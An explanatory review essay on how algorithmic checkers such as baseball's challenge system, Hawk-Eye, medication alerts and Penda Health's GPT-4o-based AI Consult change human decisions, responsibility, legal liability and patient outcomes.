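In one game, the batter Starling Marte did not challenge a third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. Reversing the call would have been worth 0.782 runs. In another, Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with the bases empty, for a gain of 0.032 runs. If a failed challenge loses the team 0.05 runs, Lowe needed to be at least 61% sure the call was wrong to justify challenging, and Marte only 6%. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that players following their rule would make more challenges and win a smaller share of them, but gain 18.5% more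 from corrections. A hospital pharmacist who can review only a few orders faces a similar choice. If a high share of the reviewed orders turn out to contain errors, the pharmacist could be passing over less certain but more dangerous cases.

### How umpires changed their calls

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. They estimated where umpires placed the edge of the strike zone and how sharply their calls changed from ball to strike there. Both measures had been changing for years, so the researchers compared 2026 with a forecast based on the earlier trend.

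In 2026, umpires called a smaller strike zone than forecast, with the bottom and both sides further in. The edge of the zone was about as sharp as forecast, so umpires had apparently become no better at telling pitches apart than the trend predicted, but they were less willing to call a strike. This mainly reduced mistaken strikes. For four-seam fastballs, the most common pitch in the data, umpires called strikes on 25% of pitches just outside the zone, down from an average of 42% in earlier seasons. They still called balls on about 15% of those just inside. For changeups, a slower pitch, mistaken strikes fell from 41% to 20%, but mistaken balls rose from 13% to 18%.

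Umpires also reacted to individual corrections. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, they called a larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game than they did after it upheld a call. After it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to call a smaller zone there, though this could be chance. Lee and colleagues could no longer detect either shift at the start of the umpire's next game. Accumulated reactions to individual reversals therefore probably don't fully explain the smaller zone in 2026.

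Expecting review may also have made umpires favor star players less. In earlier seasons, umpires generally gave batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone than other batters, which helped them, but this difference narrowed in 2026. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition of the zone, but every umpire started using the new zone and the challenge system at the same time, so the study cannot show that the prospect of review caused any of these changes.

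Comparisons within a single game avoid that problem because the definition of the zone stays the same. Almog and colleagues report that *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that umpires' thresholds can shift during a game when the pressure from challenges is uneven. This is more direct evidence that umpires respond to the prospect of review.

In both sports, officials moved away from the mistake they had been making more often and toward the machine's boundary. This shift could be defensive, but officials who had simply learned where the boundary is would shift the same way. The explanation that Almog and colleagues prefer for tennis fits baseball less well, because reversing a ball or strike call does not usually require a second, disputed ruling.

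### What carries over to other work

In tennis, Hawk-Eye is almost always right, and it corrects officials in front of a crowd. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the checker is highly accurate, because people can blame a less reliable checker when it disagrees with them. Most medication alerts are false and only the prescriber sees them, so doctors have less reason to feel embarrassed. Tennis officials had reason to avoid mistakes, but doctors may learn to avoid alerts instead, because an alert takes time to deal with even when it is wrong.

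Other research shows that the personal consequences of a decision influence what professionals choose. Almog and colleagues cite Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), who found that less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, because missing a real case is worse. They also cite Albright (2026), who found that recommendations for lenient bail changed judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same, possibly because the recommendations protected judges from blame if something went wrong. A checker's silence might protect doctors in a similar way. Neither study involved a veto-only checker, so they support the mechanism but can't be used to estimate the size of its effect in a hospital.

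Businesses also use algorithmic review. Almog and colleagues give the example of software that screens people's price changes. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden and colleagues, 2024) reports two large field experiments on this kind of screening. It is close to a veto-only checker, since a person proposes a price and the software decides whether to let it through. To measure defensive behavior, a company would have to compare the prices people propose when they expect screening with those they propose when they don't. A manager who expects the software to block a 20% increase might propose two increases of 10%, or none at all, and the company couldn't tell which had happened from the prices that finally reach customers.

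### When only action is checked

A veto-only checker can usually object only when a doctor orders something, so a doctor can avoid objections by treating fewer patients. The next table gives an invented example for 1,000 patients who might need an antibiotic, in which the checker stops half of the wrong prescriptions.

| | Wrongly treated | Wrongly left untreated | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
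| No checker | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Checker, and doctors decide as before | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Checker, and doctors prescribe less readily | 7 | 16 | 23 |

In the last row, doctors wrongly prescribe for 14 patients instead of 20, and the checker stops seven of those orders. The checker's log looks better because it has fewer wrong orders and fewer flags, but it omits the six additional patients who go without a drug they need. If leaving a patient untreated is three times as harmful as treating one unnecessarily, the total harm is 50 units without the checker, 40 with it if doctors decide as before, and 55 with it if they become more cautious.

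To detect this, a hospital has to look at patients for whom nobody ordered anything. Reviewers could examine a random sample of patients with signs of infection from before and after launch, without knowing which period each case comes from.

### Choices and records that avoid flags

Doctors may also switch to options the checker rarely flags. If it flags penicillins for every patient with a recorded allergy, a doctor may go straight to another antibiotic without asking whether the allergy is real. If it flags doses above 100 mg, some doctors may order 100 mg when the patient needs 120 mg, or split the dose between two orders. A hospital can look for an unusual number of orders at or just below the limit. Some of these will be improvements, because a limit is supposed to discourage excessive doses, so somebody has to read a sample of the charts to tell which ones are.

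People can also change what the checker reads. In one hospital study of hard stops, researchers suspected staff of entering false data to avoid being stopped. But clinicians in the Philadelphia warfarin trial rarely used the exception that would have let them lift the block themselves.

A change that avoids a flag may also make the record more accurate, as when a doctor replaces "penicillin allergy" with "upset stomach after penicillin, 2006". To identify evasion, the hospital can compare such changes with what the patient says and look for entries edited just before or after an alert. A sudden rise in the diagnoses that exempt an order from checking would also be suspicious.

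Hiding the checker's rules would make them harder to evade, but people may experiment until they learn what triggers a flag. Lee and colleagues cite research by Rahman showing that workers facing an opaque rating algorithm either experimented to raise their scores or limited their activity on the platform. Secrecy also prevents honest doctors from understanding why the checker objected.

Promising that corrections won't affect anyone's career may not stop people from changing their decisions to avoid being corrected. In Hawk-Eye's first couple of years, tennis did not use its results to assess officials, but their calls still shifted. A hospital can do more by reducing the trouble an objection causes, for example by letting a doctor dismiss a mistaken allergy flag once for each patient instead of at every order. The doctor then has less reason to choose a worse drug to avoid the flag.

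## Who is responsible when a checked decision goes wrong

A doctor who expects blame for ignoring a flag has a reason to follow it even when it is wrong. Whether that blame would be fair depends on the kind of responsibility. A person is causally responsible to the extent that their choice contributed to the outcome, morally responsible if they deserve blame, and legally responsible if a court or regulator can penalize them.

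A person can help cause harm without deserving blame for it, and can be sued even if they don't deserve blame. A doctor who cancels a needed drug because of a false alarm has helped cause the resulting harm, but may deserve no blame if the alarm is usually right, and may still have to defend a lawsuit. The employer, who chose the checker and its settings, and the developer, who built it, may also be responsible.

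### Measuring a person's causal share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows what the machine contributed. If X is the person's final choice and Y is the machine's output, this is

H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X).

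H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. (Two later papers on the measure subtract H(X) instead of H(Y), which is a misprint.)

Suppose a checker flags 50 of 100 orders, and the doctor cancels 40 of the flagged orders and 10 of the others. Half of all orders are therefore cancelled, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows whether the checker flagged an order can predict the doctor's choice 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits, so the doctor's share is 72%. The table shows the results for different rates of agreement between the doctor and the checker, with everything else unchanged.

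| Orders on which the doctor goes along with the checker | Doctor's causal share |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 100% | 0% |

The measure does not depend on whether the choices were right. The careful and careless doctors in the earlier example of override rates both have a share of 49%, because they changed the same number of flagged orders.

Douer and Meyer's measure also fits a checker imperfectly. They designed it for a machine that classifies something and a person who then acts, whereas a checker responds to an order the doctor has already written. A hard stop fully determines whether a flagged order goes through, so the measure gives the doctor a zero share of responsibility, even though the doctor wrote the order. It describes who had the final say, and only on average over many decisions.

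### How much responsibility people feel

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the measure with people's behavior and feelings. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging from a rectangle's height whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed a machine's classification of the item. Some students had an easier version of the task, which made them more accurate, and everyone worked with both an accurate machine and a less accurate one.

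| Student | Machine | Share for an ideally rational student | Share measured from actual choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students' ratings of their own responsibility rose and fell with the measured share. The large gap is in the second row, where less accurate students trusted themselves too much. They would have made better decisions by following the machine's advice every time, so a larger human share does not always lead to better decisions.

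The model also predicts that if the accurate machine raised flags far more readily, a rational student's share in that row would rise from 12% to 73%, because the flags would be less reliable. Whoever sets a checker's threshold therefore also changes how much of the decision is left to its users.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that AI makes users feel less responsible for the consequences of decisions. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, this feeling was largely accurate, because students with a better machine contributed less. Feeling less responsible is more dangerous when a checker has missed an error, because only the user can still catch it.

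### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyzes several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people behind it. The pilots who struggled against the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX could easily have been blamed in this way, even though Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

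A person can also deserve the blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways people rely too much on a machine. In weak automation bias, people follow its output or its silence without checking the contrary evidence available to them. The paper treats this as negligence, unless an unreasonable workload or poor design made the evidence impractical to check. In strong automation bias, people see the contrary evidence and defer to the machine anyway.

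Their example of strong bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples, alone and with AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

Jovchevski and colleagues object to such deference because the person is there to weigh the reasons in the case at hand. The fact that the system is usually right is a reason to trust it, but it doesn't explain why this patient should go home. A person who saw evidence against the system's answer and can offer no other reason for accepting it has not weighed the reasons in that case.

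This argument is weaker than it looks when the machine is very accurate, since a good track record is also evidence about the next patient. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a machine is far better than people and its users cannot verify its output. They also count only the 38 harmful changes as bias, though the experts presumably could not tell these from the 29 helpful ones, and blame should depend on what a person knew at the time. Their example of a loan officer is more convincing, because the officer knows that an AI learned from data with few gig workers and still accepts its verdict on an applicant with an irregular income.

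### Whether the final say justifies the blame

On the opposing view, someone who can accept or reject every objection should answer for the result. Doctors choose their profession, examine the patient and could have decided otherwise. If the blame moved to the hospital or the developer, doctors might take less care. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) adds that when life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision, even if a machine would have made the right one.

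Doctors who own a decision have to explain and justify it, but they can do that without taking the blame for faults they could not detect. Their final say also has to be real, and Douer and Meyer find that people often contribute little to the outcome even in a system that formally gives them a major role. The opposing view is strongest for flags and soft stops that leave time to read the chart, and weak for a pilot who must obey a collision-avoidance instruction within seconds.

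### A correct flag overridden

Overriding a correct flag can be the right decision on the evidence available. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, work through a case that applies easily to a checker. One decision in five is wrong, and the machine flags 69% of the wrong ones and 7% of the right ones, so on the flag alone, the chance of an error is about 70%. But the person's own observation strongly suggests that the decision is right, and the two together leave only an 8% chance of an error. A missed error loses 20 points, abandoning a right decision loses 10, and a correct choice gains 10. The expected value is then 7.6 points for overriding and −8.4 for obeying.

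Douer and Meyer score a single decision by dividing e raised to the expected value of the person's choice by e raised to the expected value of the best choice. The override scores 1, or fully reasonable, even when it ends badly. But the score of any choice worse than the best depends on the units. A choice that is one point worse scores 0.37, but the same choice scores 0.90 if the payoffs are in tens of points. An investigator can compare the expected values but should ignore the score.

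A doctor deserves little blame for overriding a penicillin warning after asking about the patient's old reaction, but does deserve blame for dismissing the warning unread, even if the patient was fine. The employer shares the blame if it let the correct warning get lost among hundreds of false ones. British regulators fined Citigroup's London firm for failures in its controls, even though the original mistake was a trader's typing error. The developer shares the blame if the alert left out information that would have shown the warning was correct.

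Managers can also lose their jobs over an ignored warning. In 2011 a trader's unauthorized deals cost the Swiss bank UBS more than $2 billion, and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its risk systems. The chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether such resignations are always justified, given how many false alarms these systems raise. But senior managers, unlike the staff who read the alerts, can act to reduce the number of false alarms.

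### A false alarm obeyed

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies an Israeli cheese factory where sensors report when a milk tank is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. The alert prompts an action instead of vetoing one, but in both cases the operator must decide whether to obey.

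Only about one alert in 4,000 is false, so even an alert that the operator doubts is 99.8% likely to be right. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and going to look costs 750 because it delays production by 15 minutes. The expected cost of obeying a doubtful alert is therefore about 11 shekels, while checking it costs almost 750. A rational operator always obeys, and so has no responsibility under the measure.

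In one study, five employees considered a scenario in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 liters of milk. A fellow operator assigned little responsibility to the operator, but the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker held the operator fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found that it was correct. Three of the five also held the operator responsible for the delay this caused.

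Five answers are only anecdotes, and the critics had a point. The supervisor had filled the ruined tank half an hour earlier, and a tank usually lasts four hours, so asking the supervisor would have exposed the error. But the room receives about 144 such alerts a day, so it would be more practical for the employer or developer to display when each tank was last filled than for someone to ask the supervisor every time.

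Obeying the checker is harder to excuse when most of its flags are false, as with medication alerts. A doctor who cancels a needed drug because of an allergy alert, without looking at the patient's allergy record, has been careless. The employer shares the blame if it punishes doctors for overriding alerts, and the developer shares it if the software didn't use information already in the record.

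### An error met with silence

When a checker misses a doctor's error, the doctor made that error without any prompting from the checker. The lack of an objection excuses the doctor only if the doctor had good reason to rely on it. If the hospital has told doctors that the software recalculates every dose, a doctor who skips the arithmetic is following policy, and most of the blame for a missed overdose belongs to the hospital. A doctor who never asks patients about allergies, despite knowing that the software reads only recorded ones, is negligent in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense.

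No checker catches everything, so a miss alone does not put the developer at fault. The developer is at fault if the software displayed "no problems found" when it had no data to check, or if the developer knew of a blind spot and did not tell the hospital. If the hospital knew of the blind spot and did not tell its doctors, the hospital is at fault instead.

### A hard stop that delayed treatment

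A doctor who cannot lift a block has a duty to treat the patient but lacks the power to do so. Douer and Meyer call this a responsibility-authority double bind in their first paper. The doctor still has to call whoever can lift the block, say how urgent the case is and look for another treatment. Beyond that, the people who set up the block are responsible.

In the Philadelphia warfarin trial, the alert delayed treatment for four patients. A hospital that introduces such an alert decides which drugs it covers, what instructions it displays and who answers calls about it at night. If a needed drug arrives three days late because nobody was available to approve it, the hospital is more to blame than the prescriber. The developer is responsible if the software blocked an order that its rules should have allowed, or failed to pass on a request to lift the block.

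### What mock jurors decided

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how an AI's verdict affects legal blame. They had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In different versions, the radiologist had no AI, an AI that had also missed the abnormality, or an AI that had found it. Some versions also gave the AI's error rates.

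AZmed, which sells radiology AI software, reports in *AI Radiology Reduces Errors and Transparency Reduces Lawsuits* that 72.9% of jurors judged against the radiologist when the AI had found an abnormality the radiologist missed. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality and when they knew the AI's error rates.

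The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. These results suggest that jurors would judge a doctor more harshly for overriding a checker's correct flag than for making an error the checker didn't flag, even if the doctor looked equally carefully both times.

The team's follow-up, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, varied how many times the radiologist reviewed the scan. Nearly 300 mock jurors read about a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when there were two reviews. With about 150 jurors in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

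A second look seems to protect the radiologist even if it reaches the same wrong conclusion. Hospitals may therefore be tempted to require second looks for legal reasons, whether or not these catch errors. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal's news site, the study cannot predict real verdicts, and nobody knows whether two reviews would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

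### How a logged override becomes evidence

A checker usually records what it flagged, when, and what the doctor did next. If the patient is harmed and sues, the patient's lawyers can normally ask for these records. They can then show that a warning was on the screen and that the doctor dismissed it, say, four seconds later, instead of having to show that a careful doctor would have noticed the danger without a checker.

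The log can mislead a jury because it shows the one correct flag but not the hundreds of false ones before it. Bernstein and colleagues' results suggest that evidence of the alert's error rate would help the doctor. But that evidence could hurt the hospital by proving that the hospital knew how often the alert was wrong.

Douer and Meyer (2023) describe a general rule for civil cases under which a claimant who shows that one explanation is more likely than the alternative recovers in full. A doctor could therefore owe full damages if there is a 55% chance that the override caused the harm, and nothing if the chance is 45%. Courts that apply comparative negligence instead divide the damages according to each party's contribution to the harm, which gives the doctor a reason to argue that the checker's design was partly at fault.

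Logging also creates an incentive to obey. Suppose a doctor thinks a flag on a drug has a 2% chance of being correct. Ignoring a correct flag would do 100 units of harm, and dropping the drug needlessly would do 5. Overriding the flag has an expected harm of 2 units and obeying it 4.9, so the patient is better off if the doctor overrides. But if the doctor expects blame only for overriding, obeying is safer for the doctor.

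Jovchevski and colleagues cite two examples of such pressure. In one survey, Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools that many of them did not consider particularly reliable, because the tools reduced their professional risk. Physicians who prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk from opioids, can become known as overprescribers and may even lose their licenses. A hospital can reduce this pressure by recording and reviewing correct decisions that doctors abandoned after false alarms, so that obeying the checker is also scrutinized.

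### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias), and disregard or override its output. Employers who use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

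These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says an amending regulation postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They begin on December 2, 2027 for most uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. The delay did not change the oversight duties for the Annex III uses, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

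Some checkers on the Annex III list may not be subject to the duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only improve the result of work a person has already completed. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a checker of benefit claims might well do that.

Making people aware of automation bias will probably solve only part of the problem, because this did not help participants in Skitka's experiment notice what the aid had missed.

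### The American guidance

In the United States, medical software is a device under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. Software that analyzes medical images fails one of them, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so a program that marks mammograms is a device. A medication checker that reads only the patient's record may be exempt.

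The most relevant criterion for a checker is that health professionals must be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The software must not be intended as the main basis for a decision about a patient. The FDA issued new guidance on the criteria on January 6, 2026. When applying this criterion, the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, the National Law Review reports. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* says the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if that is the only clinically plausible option and the software meets the other criteria.

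An alert reading "Penicillin allergy: upset stomach, 2006" would probably pass the review criterion, because the doctor can judge the evidence at once. A hard stop on an emergency drug would be less likely to pass. However, the criterion is about what the developer intends, not what doctors do, and most of the students in Lyell and colleagues' study obeyed false alarms that they could have checked.

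### Where developers stand

Developers face clearer liability in Europe than in the United States. A European directive adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective checker can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. The claimant still has to prove that the checker was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult when the checker only failed to object to someone else's error.

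In the United States, state law mostly governs liability claims against a checker's developer, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The developer can also argue that the doctor had the final say. This argument is stronger when the checker only flags a decision than when it blocks one.

An employer can also take on a developer's duties. Under the AI Act, an organization becomes subject to the provider's obligations if it sells a system under its own name, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A hospital that rewrites a checker's rules should therefore ask its lawyers whether the change counts as substantial.

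### What to put in writing before launch

An organization can settle many of these questions before anyone has an accident to explain. Its written policy should cover at least the following:

- **Division of checks.** The policy lists which checks staff may leave to the software and which they must still do themselves.
- **Standard for overrides.** Reviewers judge an override by what the person could have known at the time. Overriding a flag that proves correct is not misconduct in itself, but entering false data to avoid one is.
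- **Standard for obeying.** Staff remain free to reject a flag they have good reason to think wrong, and reviewers also examine right decisions that staff abandoned.
- **Hard stops.** A named role can lift each block at any hour within a stated time. The policy says what happens if nobody answers, and the organization accepts responsibility for the delay.
- **Settings.** A named person approves each change to a threshold or rule and records the reason.
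- **Logs.** The policy says who may read the override records, how long the organization keeps them and whether managers may use them in discipline. The organization stores each alert's measured error rate with them.
- **The developer's duties.** The contract requires the developer to disclose what the checker cannot examine, report faults promptly and keep a record of software versions. It also says who pays if a defect harms someone.

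## How to test whether a checker helps

A checker can raise accurate flags without helping patients. People may ignore the flags, take less care because they have the checker, or correct mistakes that would have been harmless. Testing whether a checker helps requires comparing people who work with it to people who work without it. One of the largest such comparisons comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, whose checker runs on a large language model.

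### How AI Consult works

Clinical officers with three years of academic training and an internship diagnose and prescribe for most of Penda's patients without a doctor. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, Penda's checker, AI Consult, automatically sends the notes in the background to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark and means no concerns. Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red is a soft stop, a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

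AI Consult suggests actions, so it is not a pure veto. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis ignored the anemia and recommended looking for a cause, and the officer added iron-deficiency anemia to the record.

AI Consult can object to something a clinician has left undone, which most checkers cannot. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged a fast heart rate, so Njeri listened to the baby's heart and heard signs of what turned out to be a congenital defect. Some of AI Consult's benefit may come from such advice, and a checker that could only object might help less.

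At first, Penda ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda later added the green check mark because officers who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming.

### The first study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout at 15 of Penda's clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software logged its verdicts without displaying them. The study compares 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, across 39,849 visits. That total is the paper's own count, but the groups in its tables add up to 39,579.

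A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how many fewer errors they found in the notes of clinicians who had AI Consult.

| | First month | Following seven weeks |
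| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. For the following seven weeks, the published figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappas from 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one, but it makes the absolute error rates hard to interpret.

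The larger reductions came after Penda began promoting the tool. At first, clinicians with AI Consult often ignored it. The final verdict was red in 35–40% of their visits, about the same as in the group where nobody could see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in the other group. Penda had also made the software faster and rewritten its instructions during the first month, so the coaching and feedback may not explain the whole drop.

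Over time, clinicians with AI Consult also triggered fewer alerts. The share of their visits with at least one red section on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the silent group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. The result is encouraging, because the experiments on complacency would suggest the opposite. But this measure covers only mistakes that AI Consult can detect. The share would also have fallen if clinicians had become more careful about those mistakes and less careful about everything else.

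Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (8%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12%).

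OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees helped analyze and report it.

### Better notes or better care

The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who gave the same care as before but recorded more of it would have appeared to make fewer errors. The physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. When Korom and colleagues had a language model rate the notes instead, its ratings showed 21.5% fewer. One would expect the larger figure if clinicians had learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

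In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 community health workers at two clinics in Nigeria examine patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

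Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the tool had improved care in 95% of cases. The physicians who compared the original and revised plans saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate for the revised plans was 0.9 percentage points lower, with a plausible range from about four points lower to two points higher. They considered the two plans equally harmful in about half of cases, and in the rest they preferred the original nearly as often as the revision.

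Academic physicians who read only the records disagreed with the physicians who had examined the patients about how much the revised plans reduced errors. For 59 patients selected because the first physician had given extreme ratings, the academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined these patients saw a drop of about four points, which could be due to chance.

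Either group of physicians could be wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have judged the long-term risks better. But the study shows that reviewers who read records can find a large benefit where a colleague who has met the patient finds little. So a hospital testing a checker should have someone independently examine at least a sample of patients.

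### The randomized trial

Four days after the first study ended, Penda's clinics began enrolling patients in a trial that measured their outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients.

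The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or specialist care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that the tool prevented failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that its effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

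The notes improved here too. In a sample of 2,000 visits, AI Consult was associated with about 1.7 times the odds that reviewers would agree more strongly that the diagnosis or the treatment plan was appropriate. But the researchers found no clear improvement in treatment of the conditions they tracked, such as fever, high blood pressure and malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

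The trial may have underestimated the tool's benefit. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study, and if they had learned from it, the two groups would differ less. The trial also introduced no incentives to use the tool, so it resembled the first month of the earlier study more than the weeks of coaching.

### How adjustment can reverse a result

Patients with AI Consult did slightly worse in the raw figures but better after adjustment. This can happen when the groups contain different mixes of patients. In the invented example below, failures are less common with the checker at both of the two clinics.

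| | Without the checker | With the checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The checker looks harmful in the last row only because three-quarters of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

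In the Kenyan trial, the clinics were also unevenly split between the groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. Chance easily produces such gaps when researchers randomize only 103 people, and the trial, unlike the first study, apparently did not balance the groups within each clinic. The statistical model also gives individual clinicians more equal weight, so one busy clinician with many failures affects the result less.

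The adjusted figure deserves more weight than the raw one because adjustment was part of the main analysis. But it depends on the statistical model, and its confidence interval is still consistent with no effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than the same result from 16 independent tests, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

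### From good flags to better outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues also asked the family physicians to review 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of the alerts and mostly so in another 42.4%. They considered it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2% and were neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers found only 28.4% of these responses justified.

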